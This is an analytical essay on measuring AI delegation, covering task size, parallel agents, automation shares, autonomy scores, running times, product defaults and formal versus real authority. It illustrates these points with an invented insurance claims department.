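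The monthly share of all requests above each threshold would separate the two explanations. In the invented department, it stays at 0.5% throughout. Johnston and colleagues report this share only for May 2026, which is too short a period to show a trend. They split it by the message's position in the conversation, and a first message was more than twice as likely as a fourth to ask for over an hour of human work. This suggests that people hand over the main job first and then send small corrections. If agents improve and need fewer corrections, the share of large requests will rise even though the jobs are the same. Counting only the first request in each conversation would avoid this problem.

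Task size has not risen everywhere. On Claude.ai, the average estimated human time fell by about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026, while the mix of users and uses was changing. This does not contradict the Codex figures, which concern a different product.

### Several agents at once

A person can also delegate more work at a time by running several agents in parallel, without making any single task larger. Johnston and colleagues measured the most agents each Codex user ran at once during the week before 11 June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time (67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users). Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

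These are weekly peaks, so they have the same weakness as the "at least one" figures. A single overlap of just over 30 seconds is enough to count. METR instead averaged the number of agents running over all the time that a person had at least one running. Of the seven staff members it studied in January 2026, the most advanced user averaged 2.3 agents, not counting any helpers those agents started. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, so most of them were working with little more than one agent at a time, even at an organisation that specialises in testing AI agents.

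OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a rising number of OpenAI researchers running four or more agents at once. This count includes subagents, which an agent launches to do part of a job, so one instruction can count as four agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

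Running agents in parallel changes the person's role from following the work to assigning it, stepping in when needed and reviewing the results. A handler in the invented department who gives one flood file to one agent can follow along and object when it misreads the policy. With five files running, the handler writes five sets of instructions, answers any agent that gets stuck, and later reviews five finished summaries without having seen most of the steps behind them.

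Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully for its researchers needed at least one human intervention. More recently, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A task of a given size can therefore be delegated all at once or in smaller parts with a person stepping in between them, and the estimate of human time is the same either way.

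Parallel work can also make delegated tasks look smaller than they are. If the handler splits a 16-hour flood file evenly among four agents, the largest recorded task drops from 16 hours to four, although the department has delegated just as much reading as before. Anyone tracking task size should therefore add up the hours for each piece of work and separately record how many agents shared it.

### Large tasks and judgment-heavy tasks

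Many long tasks don't call for judgment. Suppose the invented insurer changes its depreciation table and has to recalculate 2,000 old payments. At five minutes each, this would take a person about four weeks, but it would require no more judgment than entering payments on the computer system.

Deciding whether to raise an offer to an injured claimant or let the case go to court takes as much judgment as anything the department does, but it might take an experienced handler only ten minutes. The classifiers are especially likely to rate such a decision as small because Anthropic's prompt assumes a professional who already has all the relevant context. That leaves out the weeks in which the handler got to know the claimant and the file.

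In usage data, the size of a task is loosely connected to how much autonomy the AI has. Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude produced in the June 2026 edition of its index. The kinds of output with higher autonomy scores, such as games and presentations, also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. Tokens are only a rough stand-in for human time, and this correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

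The January edition has a more direct comparison, based on estimated human time. Requests for help with software development averaged 3.3 hours and requests about managing everyday life averaged 1.8, yet both scored about 3.5 out of 5 for autonomy. If the invented department required a manager's approval for any delegated task worth more than a day of human work, the rule would apply to the 2,000 recalculations but not to the decision about going to court.

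## How much is left to the AI within a task

Two handlers in the hypothetical claims department each give an AI agent the same flood file. One asks for a list of the damaged items in each room and reads each list before moving on to the next. The other types "work out what we owe" and leaves the agent to work unattended until after lunch. The second handler gives the agent much more latitude, although the file represents the same hours of human work in both cases.

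### Levels of automation

Engineers were already grading how much to leave to a machine in the 1970s, when Sheridan worked on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale that goes back to that work.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person does everything |
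| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

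In its second year, the invented department is at level 4 if the handler has to enter an accepted settlement by hand, and at level 5 if accepting it also sends the money. The automatic payments below $500 are at level 7 as long as each one sends a notice to a handler's inbox. If someone switches off the notices because they clutter the inbox, and handlers have to run a report to see the payments, the system moves to level 8. The payment limit is still $500, and probably nobody involved would say the change gave the AI more latitude.

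Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each function. The AI that summarises claim files in the first year does most of the analysis but does not choose any actions, and a single grade for the whole system would hide that difference.

The scale suits machines whose designers fix the level in advance, since anyone can look it up in the specification. With an AI agent, latitude can change from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes it jointly to the model, which may stop to ask a question, to the user, who chooses how much to hand over, and to the product, whose settings determine which actions need approval. Newer scales try to allow for this. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025),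 for example, define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. But a scale only provides labels, so researchers have to infer from usage records how much latitude people grant in practice. They have mostly used automation share, autonomy scores and running time.

### Automation share

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies directive and feedback-loop conversations as automation and the more collaborative types as augmentation. So far, the automation share has risen and then fallen.

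| Data from | Directive, Claude.ai | Automation share, Claude.ai | Automation share, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | no data |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | about 75% |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time in their August figures. They suggested that models had become better at getting things right first time, or that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. Three months later augmentation was ahead again, at 52%. Anthropic suggested that new features such as persistent memory and file creation might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, but judged that the underlying trend was still towards automation. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

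Some of this movement may come from changes in the classifier. Anthropic classifies conversations with its own models and replaces them as new ones come out. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the previous classifier, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic changed the classifier again for the November data. It describes the effect of such changes as modest, but the four-point difference in August was as large as the entire fall between August and November.

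The seven-point drop in directive conversations is somewhat harder to explain this way. Anthropic also found that both the rise and the fall extended across many occupations. This is evidence that more than the mix of tasks changed, but a new classifier could produce the same pattern, because it would relabel conversations in many occupations at once. Relabelling one fixed set of old conversations with every new classifier would show whether the classifier was responsible, and a company tracking its own logs could easily do the same.

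The API figures are high because a firm's software typically sends Claude some text and passes the answer on, with nobody there to chat. In November, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Anthropic's report that automation on the API fell sharply in February 2026, while augmentation rose only slightly, is therefore surprising. If both changes are as described, a growing share of API records must fit none of the five types. That share was already about 11% in August. Claude Code may be responsible, since its many small requests could be hard to label. In that case, the firms that had automated their routines may have carried on as before.

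Even a perfectly measured fall in the automation share would be ambiguous, because more back-and-forth doesn't have to mean less delegation. Suppose the invented handlers used to ask for file summaries, one request at a time, and now spend five or six messages working out a settlement with the AI. The summaries counted as directive and the settlements count as task iteration, so the automation share falls even though the AI has gone from condensing documents to influencing what claimants receive.

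It is unclear whether people delegate more or less of a task to AI as they gain experience. In the February data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate in a directive way and more likely to iterate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if users learned to hand over whole tasks, and Anthropic acknowledged that it counted against its earlier hypothesis. Similarly, Appel and colleagues found less automation in countries where people use Claude more, after adjusting for the mix of tasks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of experience, but together they make it hard to infer from a rise or fall in the automation share whether people are maturing in their use of AI or pulling back from it.

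The automation share also gives a one-line translation the same weight as a day's work.

### Autonomy scores

The index's autonomy score is meant to measure how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found the lowest scores for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and the highest for apps and websites, games and presentations, which all involve choosing among many acceptable versions.

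Autonomy and automation can move in opposite directions. In November 2025, API customers automated far more than Claude.ai users did but, according to Anthropic, gave Claude less autonomy on average. This makes sense if firms mostly automate narrow, tightly specified steps. Between November and February, both augmentation and autonomy increased on Claude.ai, so users were leaving less to Claude as measured by the automation share, but more as measured by the autonomy score.

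The June edition also reports that sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The gap is partly due to people using the products for different things. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, including some outside programming. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

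Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, which could explain why they leave more to the AI. Anthropic checked this by comparing only conversations with Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model, and the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This is plausible, but people choose which product to use, and someone who wants to hand over a whole job is more likely to open Claude Code. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what users already wanted rather than the product's effect on them.

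If the product does have an effect of its own, an organisation could give AI more latitude without deciding to. For example, the invented insurer might replace the handlers' chat window with an agent built into the claims system, only to save them copying and pasting, and latitude could go up that week.

The 0.37-point gap is hard to judge. It is about 9% of the scale's four-point range. It could arise because roughly a third of sessions score one point higher, or because a tenth score nearly four points higher, and the two cases would call for different responses. Combining Cowork with chat probably narrows the gap, because Cowork is also an agent.

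"Autonomy" also doesn't have a single meaning, even within Anthropic's own research. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic scored 998,481 tool calls from the API on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. A higher score means that the agent appears to be operating more independently, rather than following explicit human instructions. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and routine checks on whether a computer system was running averaged 8.0. Neither task involves much choice, but both score high because nobody is directing the agent at the time.

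The two scales would probably rank the invented department's work differently. Paying a $200 bicycle claim from a price table, with no handler present, would score high on the tool-call scale but low on the index scale. Drafting a reply to an angry claimant while a handler watches would score the opposite way. The payment is a concern because no handler is present, and the letter because of how much the AI chooses. Latitude includes both, so an organisation that records only one will miss part of it.

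Neither scale measures how much a choice matters. Designing a game will score higher than judging which driver caused an accident, because Claude makes hundreds of choices in the game, from the colours to the number of lives, and only one in the judgement. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level on the tool-call scale and recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute values.

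### Unattended running time

Running time can be measured without a classifier's judgment. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

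A person who starts 50 turns a day would expect to see a one-in-1,000 turn about every 20 working days. In practice, such turns are probably concentrated among a few users, and a small number of long turns can change the 99.9th percentile. Suppose the invented department runs 10,000 turns a month. If one handler starts leaving an agent to work through flood files for three hours at a time, and does so 11 times in a month, the 99.9th percentile rises to about three hours, even though the other 39 staff have changed nothing.

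The extreme turns still matter because a new way of working would appear there first. A median dominated by quick questions could stay at 45 seconds for years while some staff delegated entire projects. But the doubling describes the most ambitious uses. The stable median is just as important, because someone who hears only that "Claude Code works twice as long on its own" will get the wrong idea of what happened to ordinary users.

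After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the length of the longest turns recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

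Elapsed time is also an odd measure of latitude because it depends on how fast the work is done. Anthropic sells a fast mode in which the model writes 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of writing, the same work would take 18 minutes in this mode, even though the user left just as much to the AI. Splitting the work among subagents also shortens turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them, and Anthropic can observe only the net result.

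Questions from the AI complicate the measure further. Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question ends a turn, so a three-hour job with a question every 20 minutes appears in the data as nine short turns. If the user answers each question with "whatever you think is best", Claude has decided nearly everything, but the short turns make the job look closely supervised.

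A count of actions does not depend on speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than 100, where an action is something like reading a file or running a command.

Prompts from people the classifier rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. But experts also do different work. After controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

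More actions may not mean that the AI has more latitude. An experienced handler in the invented department might write: "List every item over $100, find the purchase date, apply the depreciation table, and flag anything without a receipt." The AI would carry out dozens of actions and decide very little. If a new colleague typed "is this claim okay?", the AI might take only three actions but make the whole judgment itself. Researchers who count actions therefore also need some measure of how much the user had already decided in the prompt.

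Both Claude Code studies also leave out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no person takes part in the session. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably have the most latitude in these sessions, so if a company moves work from interactive sessions to scheduled overnight runs, its measured running times could fall even as its agents' latitude rises.

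Other recent figures add up the running time of all a person's agents. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex tasks for a total of 2.5 hours, according to *agentic ai turns work into delegation*, a summary of OpenAI's data. At the 99th percentile the total was 71 hours, an average of nearly three agents running around the clock. These totals don't show how long agents work without a person, since thirty supervised turns of five minutes each would also add up to 2.5 hours.

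Companies other than AI developers can collect such data too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines a similar measure of turn length, taken from Claude Code's records, with GitHub data on output. The invented department could similarly match each agent turn with the claim it concerned, so that a manager could see whether the long turns were spent sorting receipts or working out liability.

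### Possible and granted latitude

Anthropic cites three pieces of evidence to argue that people give its models less latitude than the models could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If this is right, the scope of delegation could widen quickly without any improvement in AI, because people could let existing models do more.

The running time of the longest turns rose smoothly, though it should have jumped with each new release if it depended only on what models can do. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also played a part. This inference is reasonable but not very strong, because the curve is a seven-day average and users may switch to a new model gradually, so even a real jump could look like a slope. The recovery that Latent Space associates with Opus 4.6 also suggests that releases matter to some extent.

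The second comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the same would happen if there were no overhang and staff gave each improved model as much latitude as it could handle. Demonstrating an overhang would require showing that the August model would have done just as well with 3.3 interventions per session.

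The third is a comparison with tests by METR, which estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a given success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 and a success rate of 50%, it was nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh of that. This doesn't show that people use only a seventh of the available latitude, because the time horizon measures how long a person would take and the turn length measures how long Claude worked.

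The two figures are in different units, as Anthropic points out. METR's five hours is human working time, and the 42 minutes is the time the AI took. In the invented department, reading a 600-page flood file in one turn might take an agent 20 minutes, but METR's scale would count it as two days because that is how long it takes a person. Some of the longest Claude Code turns may therefore already contain more than five hours of human work, in which case the gap would be smaller than it looks or might not exist.

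Conditions in METR's tests also differ from those in organisations, because the model works without human interaction and its mistakes have no consequences outside the test. A 50% success rate is a poor guide to how much latitude to give a model, since an insurer would not let an agent settle injury claims alone if it got only half of them right. An upper limit on what a model can do is also little evidence of what people need on a given day, since most of them have no five-hour task to delegate when they type a quick question.

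An overhang may well exist, but running times can't establish how large it is. An experiment could measure it more directly. The invented department could take 200 claims it has already settled and have the agent work through a random half with its usual pauses for questions and the other half without any. Experienced handlers would then assess the results without knowing which were which. If the two halves turned out equally good, the pauses would have been unnecessary for claims of that kind.

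The result might differ from what programmers would find. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An insurer could therefore have good reason to give the model less latitude than it can handle, because the insurer would be slow to notice the model's mistakes. This kind of overhang makes it possible to catch mistakes, so closing it would have a downside.

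There is nevertheless commercial pressure to close it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. If the six hours include waiting, the agents worked for fewer than three of them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for people.

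Anyone who wants more output from the same agents will look at those delays first, and the easiest remedy is to have the agents stop less often. In the invented department, a team leader with a backlog might add a line telling the agent to continue with the most likely answer if a handler doesn't reply within ten minutes. The team leader would be thinking about the backlog, but the change would also move the affected decisions on the older engineering scale from level 5 (acting on approval) to level 6 (acting unless someone objects in time).

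## Telling wider delegation from a change in who and what is counted

Figures for latitude, breadth and task size are mostly averages over a set of users and tasks that keeps changing. For example, an AI product might have equal numbers of experienced users, who delegate 60% of their tasks, and newcomers, who delegate 20%, for an average of 40%. If, a year later, experienced users delegate 70% and newcomers 30%, but so many people have signed up that newcomers are 80% of users, the average falls to 38% even though both groups delegate more.

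### Separating behaviour from mix

A standard formula splits a change like this into a part that happened within the groups and a part due to their mix:

> change in the average = within-group part + mix part
>
> within-group part = sum, over the groups, of (share of users × change in rate)
>
> mix part = sum, over the groups, of (rate × change in share of users)

The share in the within-group part and the rate in the mix part are midpoints between the earlier and later values. Experienced users, for example, have a midpoint share of 35% and a midpoint rate of 65%.

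| Group | Share of users | Delegation rate | Within-group part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 50% → 20% | 60% → 70% | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 | 65 × (−0.3) = −19.5 |
| Newcomers | 50% → 80% | 20% → 30% | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 | 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 |
| **Total** | | | **+10 points** | **−12 points** |

If the mix of users had stayed the same, the average would have risen from 40% to 50%. The influx of newcomers lowered it by 12 points, so it fell by two points overall, to 38%.

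The split can depend on which shares the analyst uses. If only the experienced users had changed, by 20 points, the within-group part would be 10 points with the old shares, 4 with the new ones and 7 with the midpoints. An analyst should therefore say which shares they used.

The result also depends on how people move between groups. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index counts users as experienced six months after they sign up. If a newcomer who delegates 30% of their tasks reaches six months and joins an experienced group that averages 70%, the group's average falls. The formula would record this as less delegation among experienced users, even though nobody has changed what they do.

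Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show how much the mix matters in the Economic Index. They combined its data on occupations with ratings of how useful AI could be for each task, and estimated whether employment had fallen after 2022 in the occupations that scored high. Their estimates varied with the edition of the index. When they reweighted the data so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of US employment, the range between editions shrank by 51%. In the same exercise for wages, it shrank by 32%.

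Yin and Ogut attribute the part that disappeared to changes in which occupations use Claude. But the index assigns occupations based on the tasks in the conversations, so a manager who starts writing code with Claude looks like an additional programmer. Reweighting therefore removes some changes in what people use Claude for, as well as changes in who uses it.

### The gap between Claude Code and chat

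The same reasoning applies to the 0.37-point gap in autonomy scores between Claude Code and chat or Cowork, but with kinds of output instead of groups of users. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of this gap (roughly 0.25 points) to people delegating the same outputs more fully in Claude Code, and the remaining third (about 0.12 points) to a different mix of outputs.

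So most of the gap would remain if people produced the same things in both products. Some of what remains may not be fuller delegation, though, because outputs in the same category can differ. Anthropic sorts outputs into just over 30 categories, and one of them, scripts and code snippets, could cover both a ten-line script and a thousand-line one. If people take the longer scripts to Claude Code, the split counts the difference as fuller delegation, but finer categories would count part of it as a difference in what people produce.

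The products also differ in which models people use. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. The 0.25-point gap holds the kind of output constant but lets the model vary. The 0.26-point gap among conversations with Sonnet apparently holds the model constant but lets the kind of output vary, so it does not confirm the 0.25 figure. Holding both constant might leave a smaller gap than either.

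### Work that moves to another product

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, according to the March edition of Anthropic's index. Much of the programming had moved to Claude Code, so looking only at Claude.ai could give the false impression that people were delegating less of it to AI.

The migration also affects other averages. Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the hourly wage of US workers who do it, and this average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 on Claude.ai but rose on the API. The company attributes the drop mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results or the weather, and to coding work moving elsewhere.

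Combining data from Claude.ai and the API can show the opposite trend from the one within each channel. In November 2025 the automation share was 45% on Claude.ai and about 75% on the API. Suppose a firm has these shares and splits its use equally between the two, for a combined share of 60%. If the share then falls by one point in each channel while the firm moves to three-quarters API use, the combined share rises to 66.5%. Outsiders can't calculate a combined share for Claude as a whole from the published samples, because Anthropic draws a million records from each channel regardless of how much traffic it carries.

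### New classifiers and new samples

Replacing the classifier changed the automation share for August 2025 by four percentage points, and the choice of days sampled can matter just as much. In the June edition, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

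Comparing the one-week sample from February with the spring data, which include the tax deadline, would make it look as if people had begun to delegate their tax affairs. The hypothetical claims department should compare the same weeks in different years, because comparing a quiet week in June with a week of January storms would be a similar mistake.

### Product defaults

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, whereas the previous default asked the user for approval. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its apps on these plans.

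A chart of sessions without manual approval would presumably show a jump in mid-August. The agents would have gained latitude, since they do more without stopping. But the jump wouldn't show that users had come to trust the agents more, because many users would have kept the setting they were given.

The new default could reverse an earlier pattern. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude work without manual approval more often than new users did. It noted that this might be partly because people changed the default once they knew the product. New users now start without manual approval, while experienced users who chose to keep the old setting still have it. A later study could therefore find that new users give Claude more latitude than experienced users, but this wouldn't show that people become more cautious with experience.

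Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, so they can serve as a comparison group for the first weeks. If sessions without manual approval became more common on Team plans but not among Enterprise customers, the default would be the likely cause. This evidence would be imperfect because Enterprise administrators could switch the mode on themselves. An organisation studying its own use can more easily record, for each session, whether somebody chose the setting or inherited it.

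### Fixed task lists

A fixed list of tasks makes years comparable, but it has no category for work that didn't exist when the list was written. Johnston and colleagues left out messages that the classifier labelled "other" when they compared task shares in Codex. If those messages grew from 10% to 30% of the total while the other categories kept their relative proportions, a chart of these shares would not change. Chatterji and colleagues kept the leftover category in their study of ChatGPT Enterprise, where it accounts for a substantial share of messages.

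A category that is too general can also hide new work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to ask US workers which tasks they use AI for. They conclude that studies of chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. Yin and Ogut report that more than 15% of OpenAI chats in such data carry the label "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations whose task lists include it. If the invented handlers began to draft court arguments with AI, this label could cover both their old and new work, and measured breadth would stay the same.

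Letting software group the requests without a list avoids both problems. In the January edition of its index, Anthropic found groups on the API such as personalised cold sales emails to businesses (0.47% of records) and building systems to process invoices (0.24%). But the groups may differ each time, which makes them hard to follow over the years. It is better to keep the fixed list for trends, report the size of "other" every time, and use the software's groups to find out what "other" contains.

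### What one provider can see

Coverage looks lower in Google's first index of this kind than in Anthropic's. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that Google analysed nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and found activity in 68% of occupations. In the median occupation with any recorded use, 21% of tasks passed Google's threshold. AI use can therefore have reached at least a quarter of tasks in fewer than half of those occupations, or at most about 34% of all occupations, compared with 49% in Anthropic's index.

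Anthropic's figure is cumulative, while Google's covers two weeks, and the companies set different thresholds. Neither figure covers people's use of the other company's product. The figures therefore do not show that Claude users delegate more widely than Gemini users.

The same gap affects studies of firms. The data that Chatterji and colleagues used leave out personal accounts, other OpenAI plans, the API and all other providers. If the invented insurer replaced ChatGPT Enterprise with Claude, delegation would appear to fall sharply in OpenAI's records and rise sharply in Anthropic's, although the handlers were doing the same work as before. If the insurer gave its staff ChatGPT Enterprise for the first time, some of the apparent growth would be work they had previously done on personal accounts. Only the insurer could put together a record covering every provider it used, and that record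 would still miss whatever staff continued to do on their own phones.

### API calls that cannot be joined

In Anthropic's data for November 2025, the average API record, a single request, represented an estimated 1.7 hours of human work, compared with 3.1 hours for a Claude.ai conversation. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of records and 67% of conversations. Firms may well give the API smaller tasks. But some of the difference could arise because one job is spread over many records, and a request from the middle of a job may look unfinished when read alone.

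Sampling individual actions creates a related distortion. Anthropic drew tool calls at random for its February study and warns that this gives extra weight to work that takes many steps. If the invented department's AI handled ten flood files with 300 tool calls each and 1,000 bicycle claims with one call each, the flood files would be 1% of the claims but 75% of the calls. A switch to an agent that works in smaller steps would raise the flood files' share of calls without any change in what the department delegates.

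The records also don't show what happens to Claude's output after the customer receives it. An agent that appears to act alone may have a person reviewing its work in the customer's own software, and Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude orders is real or part of a test.

These gaps make one of Yin and Ogut's results harder to interpret. With Claude.ai data, they found that employment fell in more exposed occupations, but with API data the estimate changed sign in every edition they could test. They attribute the difference to the channels having different users, arguing that classification errors should affect both channels alike because Anthropic uses the same classifier for both. But the classifier reads whole conversations in one channel and fragments in the other, which weakens this argument. The API estimates were also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the change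 of sign is uncertain.

A firm can solve the problem for its own data by attaching an identifier to each request. The invented department could use the claim number, which would also link the AI's work to any later review.

### Study designs that help

Chatterji and colleagues found that output grew roughly fourfold among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. Because this set of firms is fixed, new customers can't account for the growth, but it could come from employees who had never logged in before. The researchers also observed job titles only once, so they can't tell when somebody changed roles.

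Following the same individuals over time is a stricter test. Wilmers and colleagues did this with Anthropic employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that adopters had always been more productive, though employees may also adopt a tool when they have more to do. Most usage studies can't follow people in this way. Anthropic's study of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That average of fewer than two sessions per person is too low to track how individuals' use changes, although the sample is large enough to track use of the product as a whole.

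**Time since adoption.** Comparing every firm in its 26th week, as Chatterji and colleagues do, prevents a firm in its second year from being compared with one in its second week. It leaves two problems. Firms reach week 26 on different dates and therefore with different models:

> calendar date = adoption date + time since adoption

Any two of these quantities determine the third, so no amount of data can fully separate the effects of experience, better models and being an early adopter without a further assumption. The sample also includes only organisations that were still active in week 26. It leaves out those that tried the product and gave up, which probably makes adoption look smoother than it was.

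The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer users. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. This could mean that people gradually bring more work to Claude. It could also reflect who stayed, since Anthropic points out that it can't observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since left.

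**The same task across years.** Comparing like with like can shrink a difference considerably. Conversations of experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users, but only about 3 points more often when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. So around two-fifths of the gap came from the choice of tasks. (With further controls, including the model and the country, it was about 4 points.)

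Researchers could make the same comparison between years, for instance by following the autonomy score for reviewing insurance claims alone. This would remove the effect of casual users asking about sports, but it would not show whether the claims had become larger or more contentious under the same label. It would also leave out any task that people began to delegate only later, so it is much better for measuring latitude than breadth.

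A classifier's labels can be checked against independent records. Johnston and colleagues compared theirs with job titles, and surveys of workers allow a broader check. So far, platform-based measures have matched surveys poorly. None of those that Yin and Ogut examined had a correlation above 0.41 with how many workers in an occupation say they use AI at work. In the survey data from Bick and colleagues, the top 5% of tasks account for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in chat-based data.

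Classifier errors may not explain all of this, because surveys count workers and logs count conversations. If each of the invented handlers had 90 conversations a month about letters and ten about suspicious claims, a survey would find the two uses equally common, while a perfectly accurate log would show a ratio of nine to one. A check is most informative when both sources count the same thing, such as payments the AI proposed and payments in the insurer's accounts.

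The direction of a classifier's errors also matters. Anthropic hand-checked a classifier that judged whether a person was involved in a tool call. The classifier was almost always right when it found nobody, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, for example because the agent was analysing a message that someone had written. An agent that reads claimants' letters could therefore look supervised. If the department gave it more letters to read, measured human involvement might rise while actual involvement fell, so checking the classifier only before the change would not be enough.

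## Who makes the decisions

A record that a person approved an action shows who had the right to decide, but not who controlled the outcome. Economists studied this difference in companies long before AI, because boards and managers formally approve many decisions that their subordinates have in effect already made.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several options, and a subordinate looks into them and recommends one. Either may or may not find out what each option is worth. A superior who finds out picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who doesn't find out accepts the recommendation, because some options are so bad that choosing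 blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority when they are informed and the superior is not:

> chance that the subordinate controls the decision = (1 − E) × e

E is the chance that the superior finds out, and e is the chance that the subordinate does.

In the invented claims department, the handler is in the superior's position and the AI in the subordinate's. If handlers work out 60% of claims themselves and the AI has a well-founded proposal for 90%, the AI controls 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of settlements. If handlers work out only 10% in a busy winter, the AI's share rises to 81%, even though the handlers have the same right to set the amount as before.

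Accepting a recommendation without checking it can be perfectly sensible. In the model, finding out is worth this much to the superior:

> value of finding out = (1 − α × e) × B

A superior has less reason to investigate the options when the subordinate is more often informed and more trustworthy. B is what the superior gains from their own favourite option, and α is the average fraction of B they gain from the subordinate's favourite. If the subordinate is informed half the time and α is 0.6, the superior gains 70% of B on average by finding out which option they themselves prefer. If the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and α is 0.95, the gain is less than 15% of B.

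Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors lose real authority when they oversee many subordinates or have to decide quickly. AI can create both conditions, since a system that drafts proposals in seconds gives each handler more proposals to review and leads claimants to expect same-day answers.

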